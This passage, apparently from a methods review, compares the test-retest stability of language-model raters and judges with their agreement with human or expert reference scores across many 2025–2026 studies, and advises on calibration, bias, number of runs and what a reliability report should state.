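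Other fields show the same ordering. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, four models rated how safely chatbots handled conversations about suicide. Alpha over five runs of the same model ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, but alpha across the four models was 0.78. In *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026), a study of student writing, consistency was strong among the human raters and among the AI systems but moderate between the two groups.

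The gap was much wider in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, on AI answers about global health. The table gives the average kappa for each kind of comparison:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One model with itself | 0.90 |
| One model with another | 0.53 |
| One person with another | 0.32 |
| A model with a person | 0.22 |

The human evaluators agreed with one another so little that no rater could have agreed with them closely. But noise in the human scores cannot fully explain the models' low agreement with them. A more consistent rater using the same criteria should have agreed with a person better than a second person did, and the models did worse. The models must therefore have applied different criteria from the human evaluators.

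### Reversed rankings with larger models

The two criteria also conflict in larger models. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four models score 122 summaries that medical students had written about fictional patients. Each model scored six qualities, such as factual accuracy and how well the student narrowed down the possible diagnoses. The researchers compared these scores with the ones two experts had agreed on after discussion.

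Every model ran five times at temperature 0 with each of four prompts. The table shows results for the simplest prompt, which contained only the rubric and the case, and for the most detailed, which added three scored examples with explanations and a request to think step by step.

| Model | Stability, simple prompt | Agreement, simple prompt | Stability, detailed prompt | Agreement, detailed prompt |
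|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

With the simple prompt, Claude never changed a score, but Mistral Large's scores were clearly closer to the experts'. Stability was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and counts every mismatch equally. Agreement was measured with Gwet's coefficients, which tend to be higher when most texts get the same score. Either measure can therefore be used to compare models, but Mistral Large's 0.66 and 0.82 are on different scales and can't be compared directly with each other. Counting exact matches gives the same ranking, with Mistral Large giving the experts' score 76% of the time and Claude 59%.

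The detailed prompt raised Claude's agreement from 0.63 to 0.77, while its stability barely changed. Someone who tested only stability would have concluded that the examples made no difference. However, the researchers refined the prompts mainly on Mistral 7B, which may have favoured the larger model from the same company.

Stadler and colleagues also report ICCs of at least 0.88 for every model, even Mistral 7B, which is far higher than some of the kappas. Much of the gap arises because their ICC describes the average of five runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.88 for five runs corresponds to about 0.59 for one. They suggest that systematic bias explains the gap, but a bias that is the same on every run cannot explain it.

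Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, found a milder reversal. Three models each scored 996 short science answers three times on five qualities. Zhao and Li averaged the scores across the five qualities and used official labels marking each answer correct or incorrect as the reference.

| Model | ICC, one run | Identical scores between runs | Correct answer ranked above incorrect one |
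|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.977 | 72% | 90.0% |
| Qianwen | 0.945 | 41% | 87.2% |
| GPT | 0.935 | 36% | 90.9% |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. GPT was the least stable model but agreed most closely with the labels, though its lead over DeepSeek is too small to matter much. The models' average scores correlated with one another at about 0.90 and with the labels at only 0.56 to 0.63. The correlations with the labels look worse than they are because the labels group partly correct answers with irrelevant ones. The models gave partly correct answers about 2.5 out of 4 and irrelevant ones about 1.6. This distinction seems reasonable, but it lowers the correlation.

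Frohn's own experiment used more recent models, released between December 2025 and March 2026. They read 900 conversations in which high school students explained their answers to mathematics problems, and decided whether each student had met two or three criteria. The reference was the majority verdict of three trained people. At temperature 1, without extended reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Stability | Agreement, one run | Agreement, vote of seven runs |
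|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.887 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.903 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Of the four models, the two least stable agreed most closely with people. Their lead may be due to chance, because the four models did not differ significantly in a larger analysis that included higher reasoning settings. Stability therefore did not seem to help identify the best rater.

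The extra runs helped little. If kappa behaved like a correlation, averaging seven runs should have raised Nano's agreement to about 0.79. A majority vote gains less than an average because it treats a four-to-three split the same as a unanimous one. Changing the model or its settings helped more. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before each verdict raised its agreement from 0.701 to 0.760, and a larger Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 0.794.

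Frohn also ran each model once at temperature 0. This made almost no difference for the two larger models, but Nano's agreement fell from 0.750 to 0.564. Random sampling alone can hardly explain this drop, because Nano's verdicts at temperature 1 were so consistent that its most likely reply should usually have matched the majority verdict of seven runs, which had an agreement of 0.761. Whatever the cause, a school that chose temperature 0 to make Nano repeatable would have got much worse scores.

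### An unstable rater that agrees better with people

An automated rater can also agree with people more than it agrees with itself. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. Three doctors and six models graded 902 answers from medical exams in Paris as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the doctors' majority score was the reference. Mistral Pro graded the answers twice. Quadratic weighted kappa between its two rounds was 0.36, while kappa with the reference was 0.63 in the first round and 0.56 in the second.

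These results match the pattern of rater B, with a lot of run error and little method variance. If we treat kappa as a correlation and the doctors' majority as free of error, two runs that have nothing in common except what they share with the doctors should agree at 0.63 × 0.56, or 0.35. The observed figure was 0.36, so there is no sign of repeatable preferences peculiar to the model. We would reject this rater if we used only a stability test. Averaging its runs could be a better remedy, since the formulas predict that the average of five runs should agree with the doctors at about 0.85.

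Sidali and colleagues did not test this prediction, and there are reasons to doubt it. Each prompt contained many students' answers to the same question, so one mistake, such as attaching scores to the wrong students, could make the whole batch of scores wrong. With only 12 questions, a few such mistakes could dominate the results. The estimate of 0.36 also comes from a single pair of runs. A fairer test would grade each answer in its own session, at least five times, and compare the averages with the doctors' scores.

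### Raters that do well on both

In the same exams, Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 0.93 between its own grading rounds and 0.88 to 0.90 with the doctors' majority. Pairs of doctors agreed at 0.90 to 0.92. When the three doctors regraded the answers after at least three months, their kappas with their own earlier scores were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.98. Claude would therefore meet the human standard for both stability and agreement, although a majority of three doctors is easier to match than a single doctor, and the model had no three-month wait between rounds.

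Two of the doctors agreed with each other more than the ceiling formula allows. Their retest kappas of 0.85 and 0.90 imply a maximum of about 0.87, but their agreement in the first round was 0.92. Most likely, at least one doctor's standards changed before the second round, so the retest figures probably understate how carefully the doctors graded the first time. GPT-5's results show that both tests are still needed, because its stability of 0.85 was within the doctors' range but its agreement with them, 0.77 to 0.79, was below the range of their agreement with each other.

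A program for coding the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ten inkblots, also did well on both criteria. In a 2026 study, GPT-4.1 Mini coded whether each response described something damaged or sad, such as a butterfly with a broken wing. The program coded 2,176 responses from 84 patients in three separate sessions.

| Comparison | Single responses (kappa) | Total per patient (ICC) |
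|---|---|---|
| Program with itself | – | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Program with a trained assessor | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Experienced assessors with each other, from earlier research | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The program's agreement with itself (0.97 to 0.99) was measured on patients' totals, but its agreement with the assessor (0.72 to 0.74) was measured on single responses, so comparing the two ranges would be misleading. Patients gave about 26 responses each, and many disagreements over single responses cancel out in the total. On totals, the program agreed with the assessor about as well as experienced assessors agree with each other, but on single responses it did worse than trained students, whose kappa in the earlier research was 0.81. Agreement on totals matters more in practice because psychologists interpret the totals.

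The researchers then added a third method, a long questionnaire in which the same patients described their own mood and anxiety. The program's totals correlated with five of its scales at 0.59 to 0.71, and the assessor's at 0.54 to 0.65. If the program's totals had depended on something irrelevant, its correlations should have been lower than the assessor's. With only 84 patients, its slightly higher correlations are not good evidence that it is better. The patients were also a selected group who approached both tests in a similar way, which was already known to produce strong correlations. The sample is therefore suitable for comparing two coders but provides little evidence of how well inkblots measure distress in general.

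*Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* reports a similar result for a test in which patients describe a picture. The models' error rates were statistically similar to those of human raters, and their scores were more consistent across runs. Stable models seem most likely to also agree with people on tasks like these, which have explicit scoring criteria.

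### The results together

Five of these studies measured both stability and agreement with a reference for several raters: Tiwari; Stadler and colleagues; Zhao and Li; Frohn; and Sidali and colleagues. The most stable rater was also the closest to the reference only in Sidali and colleagues. In two of the other four, the differences in agreement were too small to establish that the most stable rater really agreed less, so the evidence does not show that stability is harmful. It does suggest that stability is a poor way to choose between raters that are already fairly stable.

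Low stability is more informative. Mistral 7B was the least stable model in Stadler's study and agreed least with the experts under both prompts. Mistral Pro came last on both tests among the four models with retest results in the Paris exams. The ceiling formula predicts this pattern for single runs.

The coefficients in the table below differ between studies, so the rows show patterns and not a ranking.

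| Study and rater | Stability | Agreement | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari, LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% identical scores | Correlation 0.28 with people | Stable, poor agreement |
| *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, average model | Kappa 0.90 | Kappa 0.22 with people | Stable, poor agreement |
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ICC 0.98 | Alpha 0.63 with another model | Stable, moderate agreement, no human reference |
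| Xue and colleagues, five models | Almost perfect | Kappa at most 0.60 with people | Stable, moderate agreement |
| Stadler and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt | Kappa 1.00 | Gwet 0.63 with experts | Most stable, but a less stable model agreed better |
| Zhao and Li, GPT | ICC 0.94 | 90.9% of pairs ranked as in the labels | Least stable, closest to the labels by a small margin |
| Frohn, four models | Kappa 0.89 to 0.97 | Kappa 0.70 to 0.76 with people | Less stable models agreed slightly better |
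| Sidali and colleagues, Mistral Pro | Kappa 0.36 | Kappa 0.56 to 0.63 with doctors | Unstable, agreement limited mainly by run error |
| Sidali and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa 0.93 | Kappa 0.88 to 0.90 with doctors | Good on both |
| Rorschach program, totals per patient | ICC 0.97 to 0.99 | ICC 0.94 to 0.95 with an assessor | Good on both |

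## Choosing a criterion and acting on the result

The choice between stability and agreement depends on what someone will do with the scores. Health researchers have long sorted questionnaires by purpose. *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?* describes a scheme with three purposes: measuring change in a patient over time, classifying people against an external criterion, and telling people apart when no such criterion exists. A questionnaire needs different properties for each purpose, and so does an automated rater.

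| Use of the scores | What the rater needs | What it can get away with |
|---|---|---|
| Grading one person's work | Low run error and agreement in absolute score | Very little |
| Tracking change over time | The same standard in every model version | A constant bias |
| A variable in a regression | Errors unrelated to the other variables | A constant bias, some run error |
| Comparing two systems | No preference for either system's style | A bias equal for both, a lot of run error |

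### Grading one person's work

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a panel would give an essay 62. The model's average over many runs is also 62, but single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the essay fails on 31% of single runs and 16% of four-run averages. Now suppose the model scores 5 points too low, so its average is 57. The essay then fails on 77% of single runs and 93% of four-run averages, so averaging makes the wrong result more likely.

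Sunkavalli compared pass/fail decisions based on human and model scores for the Portuguese essays, using a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000. With the model Nova Lite, 56% of the essays passed by the human score but failed by the model's. After he corrected the model's bias using 100 human-scored essays, that share fell to 10%, but the share that passed only by the model's score rose from 1% to 16%. The two scores still led to different decisions for about a quarter of the essays, though errors in the human scores must account for some of these. He concluded that none of his twelve models was fit to make such decisions unassisted.

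### Tracking change over time

A constant bias does not affect a school's comparison of this year's average with last year's, but a new model version may have a different bias. Rescoring a fixed set of texts can reveal the difference. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses such a set to tell a change in the rater from a change in the texts being scored. Because the fixed texts stay the same, the rater has changed if their scores shift by more than run error can explain.

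The right response to a new version of a rater model depends on how its scores differ from the old version's. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models on research proposals. They recommend recalibration if the new version only moves all scores up or down. If it also ranks the texts differently, no conversion of the old scores can recover the new order, so users must either rescore the old texts or keep using the old version. If the new version no longer distinguishes between texts, they advise against using it. Mistral Small 3.2 failed in this way, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score. A comparison of averages would have shown only that it was more lenient than version 3.1.

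Run error reorders some proposals even when the version stays the same, so Zhang and Yang also scored the proposals twice with the same version. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, 39% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, about 35 percentage points more than between two runs of one version. Between the Qwen models, 37% changed, but this was only 12 points more than between runs.

Where recalibration is enough, it works well for averages. When Sunkavalli calibrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 human-scored essays, the false 133-point decline between them disappeared on average, though any single calibration was typically off by about 7 points.

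### Scores as a variable in a regression

Researchers also use scores to answer other questions, such as whether students who write better essays later earn more. If the score is the only explanatory variable, run error shrinks its estimated effect. With a stability of 0.65 and no method variance, the estimated slope is 65% of the true one. If the score is the outcome, run error makes the estimated slope less precise, but it is still correct on average.

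Method variance is more dangerous because it can be related to the other variables. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that such errors can push an estimate in any direction and even reverse its sign. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case, and we can apply it to a school testing a writing course. Half of the students take the course. On average, the model scores their essays 2 points too high, perhaps because the course teaches a style that raises the model's scores, and scores the other essays 2 points too low. The average error across all essays is zero, but the estimated effect of the course is 4 points too high. If the course made essays 3 points worse, the school would conclude that it made them 1 point better.

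*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that even labels more than 90% accurate can bias a later analysis. One remedy is to have people label a random sample of the texts, then use those labels to estimate the model's error and remove it from the result. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) tested a correction of this kind in a simulation, with trusted labels for a tenth of the texts. When the codebook (the written definitions that coders follow) left out part of what the researcher wanted to measure, bias remained even as the model's error rate approached zero.

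### Comparing two systems

Suppose two chatbots each answer 400 questions, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 with a run error of 10 points. The run error in each chatbot's average is 10/√400, or 0.5 points, and the error in the difference between the averages is

√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.7 points

Now suppose the chatbots are equally good, but the judge gives one of them 3 extra points for its style. The expected difference is 3 points, more than four times the random error, so the favoured chatbot would almost always score significantly higher in a test that allowed only for run error. Using 40,000 questions per chatbot would reduce the random error to 0.07 points but leave the 3-point bias unchanged.

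A judge's preference can even hide a real improvement. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a system change raises the share of satisfactory outputs from 63% to 65%. The judge approves 90% of the satisfactory outputs from the old system but only 87% of those from the new one, and it wrongly approves 5% of the unsatisfactory outputs from each. It therefore approves 58.55% of all the old outputs and 58.30% of the new ones, so a gain of 2 percentage points appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

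Automated judges do favour some companies' systems over others, and it is hard to predict which. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies more than the voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured systems from its competitor Anthropic.

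The remedy is to estimate the judge's bias separately for each system, using human scores on a sample of that system's answers. This takes many human scores. If the gap between the judge's score and a person's has a standard deviation of 10 points, scoring 50 answers from each system gives a standard error of 2 points in the estimate of how much the judge favors one system over the other. Scoring 200 from each reduces it to 1 point.

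A judge with an unknown preference can still rule out systems that are much worse than the rest. Han and colleagues recommend this use after a comparison of five models. The judge and the human raters ranked the same two models at the bottom, but the human raters' favourite came only third in the judge's ranking. The evidence is thin, because the bottom two of five would match by chance one time in ten, but the recommendation is consistent with the arithmetic above.

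### Four possible results

There are four possible results when an automated rater is tested on both criteria. The rater passes a criterion if it reaches a level that the researcher chose in advance for this use and these texts, such as the level people reach on those texts.

| Result | Likely causes | Next check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | Good scores, or errors shared with the reference | Bias, groups of writers, an external outcome | Use the scores and monitor them |
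| Passes only stability | Bias, method variance or a poor reference | A second round of reference scores, then the pattern of disagreements | Recalibrate, revise the rubric, add a different method or improve the reference |
| Passes only agreement | Run error | Whether agreement rises when runs are averaged | Average more runs |
| Passes neither | A vague rubric, a task too hard for the model, or texts too alike | The spread of scores, and whether people can apply the rubric | Revise the rubric or scale, change the model, or use people |

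A rater that passes both tests may still score some people unfairly. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, had six models score aspiring school principals' written or spoken answers about hiring teachers, then tested whether the gap between model and human scores depended on a person's race or sex. The differences were generally small and not statistically significant. But only about 13% of the 200 participants were not White, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. It also could not detect a bias that the models and the human scorers shared.

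When a rater passes the stability test but not the agreement test, more runs waste money. The first thing to check is the human scores used as the reference. If people change many of their own scores on a second reading, more human readings may be all that is needed. If the reference is sound, the pattern of disagreements suggests what to fix.

A roughly constant difference calls for recalibration, which needs few human scores. In Sunkavalli's study, calibrating on ten essays gave about three quarters of the improvement that a hundred did. But a calibration applies only to the rubric it was made with. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the models' severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations.

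Disagreements may instead cluster on a few criteria. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 credited answers with 10.4% of the points they had not made and missed only 0.1% of the points they had made. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a good start. When a judge compares pairs, the order of the answers is another common cause of disagreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest alpha of 0.99 on MT-Bench, yet 19% of its verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. To address this, Han and Kim judged every pair in both orders and counted a reversal as a tie.

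If the disagreements follow no fixable pattern, a different method may help, but only as far as its errors differ from those of the current one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* examined majority votes among similar judges. Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the vote's accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for shared errors missed it by less than 1.

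Han and Kim found that adding a second judge from another company helps mainly when the first judge is poor. They tested 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner in the human votes. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite each picked the right winner in 22 pairs and got the same one wrong, so requiring them to agree changed nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only 7. Requiring Luna and Haiku to agree left 8 conclusions, of which 7 were right, but gave no answer for the other 15 pairs. Without human votes, a user could not have told whether the second judge was helping.

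For a rater that passes only the agreement test, the remedy is more runs. Rubin and Grissom recommend about ten, based on a trial with 50 runs in which they looked for the bend in the curve where extra runs stop reducing the error much. That method has a flaw. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs whatever the rater, so in a trial of 50 runs the bend should come at about nine runs for a steady rater and an erratic one alike. In a trial of 100 runs it would come at about 14. It is better to start from the precision the decision requires:

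runs needed = (within-text standard deviation / acceptable error)²

If single runs vary by 4 points and the school can accept an error of 2, four runs are enough. If it can accept only 1, it needs sixteen.

A rater may fail both tests because it had nothing to distinguish. In the study by Han and colleagues, the judge gave 59 of 60 texts the top score for coherence, and no coefficient means much with so little variation. The researcher should first check the spread of scores, then ask a few people to apply the same rubric. If they also disagree with one another, the problem is probably the rubric. If they agree, the problem is more likely the model, and a stronger one or a different way of asking may solve it. Training is another option where labelled comparisons are available. Licht and colleagues found that small models trained on as few as 1,000 human-labelled pairs could match or beat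 much larger models given only instructions.

### The case for relying on stability

Often no trusted reference exists, and collecting one would cost more than the project is worth. Even when human raters are available, testing the automated rater's consistency first, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* does, avoids wasting their effort on a rater that is too inconsistent to use.

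Human scores may also be a poor standard. Rubin and Grissom point out that people tire as they score and their standards can drift. Fairness is another argument for stability. Two students who submit equally good work should not get different grades because of random sampling, and a stable rater at least applies the same rule to everyone.

Han and Kim's results give this side some support. The two judges that repeated their verdicts most often, Flash-Lite and Haiku, also agreed most with the voters, and Luna ranked last on both measures. But the study had only five judges, and most of the studies that measured both criteria found no such relationship.

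Stability is still not evidence of accuracy. Without a reference, a researcher should claim only that the scores are repeatable. Using several imperfect methods can partly substitute for a reference. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* develops a correction that needs at least three sets of labels, none of which has to be trusted, but labels from three language models that tend to make the same errors would be a weak basis for it. Noise in human scores is a reason to collect more of them, since averaging over several people reduces the noise. The fairness argument is strong against run error but weak against method variance. A rater that marks down a regional dialect applies the same rule to every essay, but only the students who write in that dialect lose marks.

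### The case for relying on agreement

Repeatable errors are in one respect worse than random ones, because they affect the same kind of student each time and don't partly cancel over a year of assignments as random errors do. Rerunning the model on appeal will not uncover them either.

The main objection is that a judge can agree with humans and still be wrong. In Han and Kim's study, the cheap Claude Haiku agreed with voters more than the larger Claude Opus did. They warn that this shows only which model's preferences were closer to the voters', and that a more careful judge might well agree less with people who vote quickly. They also found that three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Because each pair had only one vote, it is impossible to tell whether the judges shared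 a bias or the voters sometimes chose the worse answer.

This objection is right, but it is an argument for a better reference. Researchers can use trained readers, collect several readings of each text, and have new readers settle the largest disagreements without knowing which score came from the model. When Licht and colleagues did something similar, the annotators mostly sided with the model, which repeated runs could not have revealed.

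For decisions that affect people, agreement between methods should carry more weight than stability, which should serve as a preliminary test. Stability is enough by itself only when the question is about repetition, such as how many runs to pay for.

### External outcomes

A third check is whether the scores predict something outside the rating process, such as students' later grades. This check does not depend on the human panel's opinions, but the outcome has to be one that the scores should predict. Schultzberg used 183 experiments from the news site Upworthy to test whether a judge's scores predicted which headlines would attract more clicks. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The differences between headlines were fairly reliable on both measures, at 0.93 for ratings and 0.74 for clicks. Even after a correction for measurement error, differences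 in ratings explained only about 2% of the variance in click differences.

That result shows that an editor who wanted clicks should not have relied on the scores, no matter how stable they were or how closely they matched human ratings of clarity. The judge may still have rated clarity accurately, since a vague headline can attract clicks by making people curious.

Later grades depend on much besides writing, so even perfect essay scores would predict them only loosely. It is therefore more useful to compare how well the model's scores and the panel's scores predict those grades. If the panel's scores do clearly better, the model is missing something that matters.

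The check also becomes harder once the scores are in use. If a college admits students by their essay scores, it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Schultzberg discusses the same problem for companies that release software based on a judge's scores, and recommends still testing a random share of the decisions in a proper experiment. A college could similarly admit a few applicants at random from those just below the cutoff.

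### What a report should state

Planning has to come before data collection because some gaps cannot be filled afterwards. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, describe a student who asked for statistical advice only after collecting measurements at 2,625 points in diseased arteries. Two people had examined tissue samples, and a third had examined, only once, images from a different technique. The third person's results differed systematically from the others', but the design could not separate the effect of the person from that of the technique. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, the comparison was never published.

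The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) date from 2011. Their 15 items include the number of raters, texts or patients, and repeat measurements. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues are preparing an update, described in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (2026), but their review of methods leaves out automated systems. Anyone reporting on a language model will therefore probably still have to add details such as the prompt and the model version.

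Intervals matter because small samples of human scores are less informative than they look. Rubin and Grissom found that samples of 8% to 30% of their written answers, roughly 11 to 42 texts, gave an agreement figure within 5% of the full-sample value. But they averaged the figures from 50 random samples of each size, and a real study has only one sample. If the true correlation is 0.80, a single sample of 11 texts can easily give a correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95, and one of 42 texts anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.9. If many texts answer the same question, the interval should also allow for possibly related errors, as Zhu did by resampling whole questions.

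A report on an automated rater should state:

- **Texts:** how many there were, how the researcher chose them, and how widely their scores varied.
- **Runs:** how many times the rater scored each text, whether each run began a fresh session, and what happened to unusable replies.
- **Settings:** the full prompt and rubric, the scale, the temperature and the order of any paired answers.
- **Model version:** the exact name, the service that ran it and the dates of scoring.
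- **Stability:** the coefficient and its interval, whether it describes one run or an average, and the within-text standard deviation in points.
- **Agreement:** the coefficient and its interval, who or what supplied the reference scores, and how many readings each one averages.
- **Bias:** the average difference in points, overall and for weak and strong texts separately, with the rates of wrongful passes and fails if there is a pass mark.
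- **Human benchmark:** the same coefficients for people who scored the same texts under the same conditions.
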